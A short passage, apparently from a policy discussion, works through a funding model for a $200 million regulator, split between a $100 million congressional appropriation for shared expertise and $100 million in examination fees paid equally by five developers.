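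For a $200 million regulator, Congress might appropriate $100 million for shared expertise and charge developers the $100 million it takes to examine them. Five developers paying equal shares would each pay $20 million. If one left, the cost of examining it would end, and the other four would still pay $20 million each. The regulator would keep its laboratory and specialist staff if a developer left, but it would again need a vote in Congress for half of its budget.
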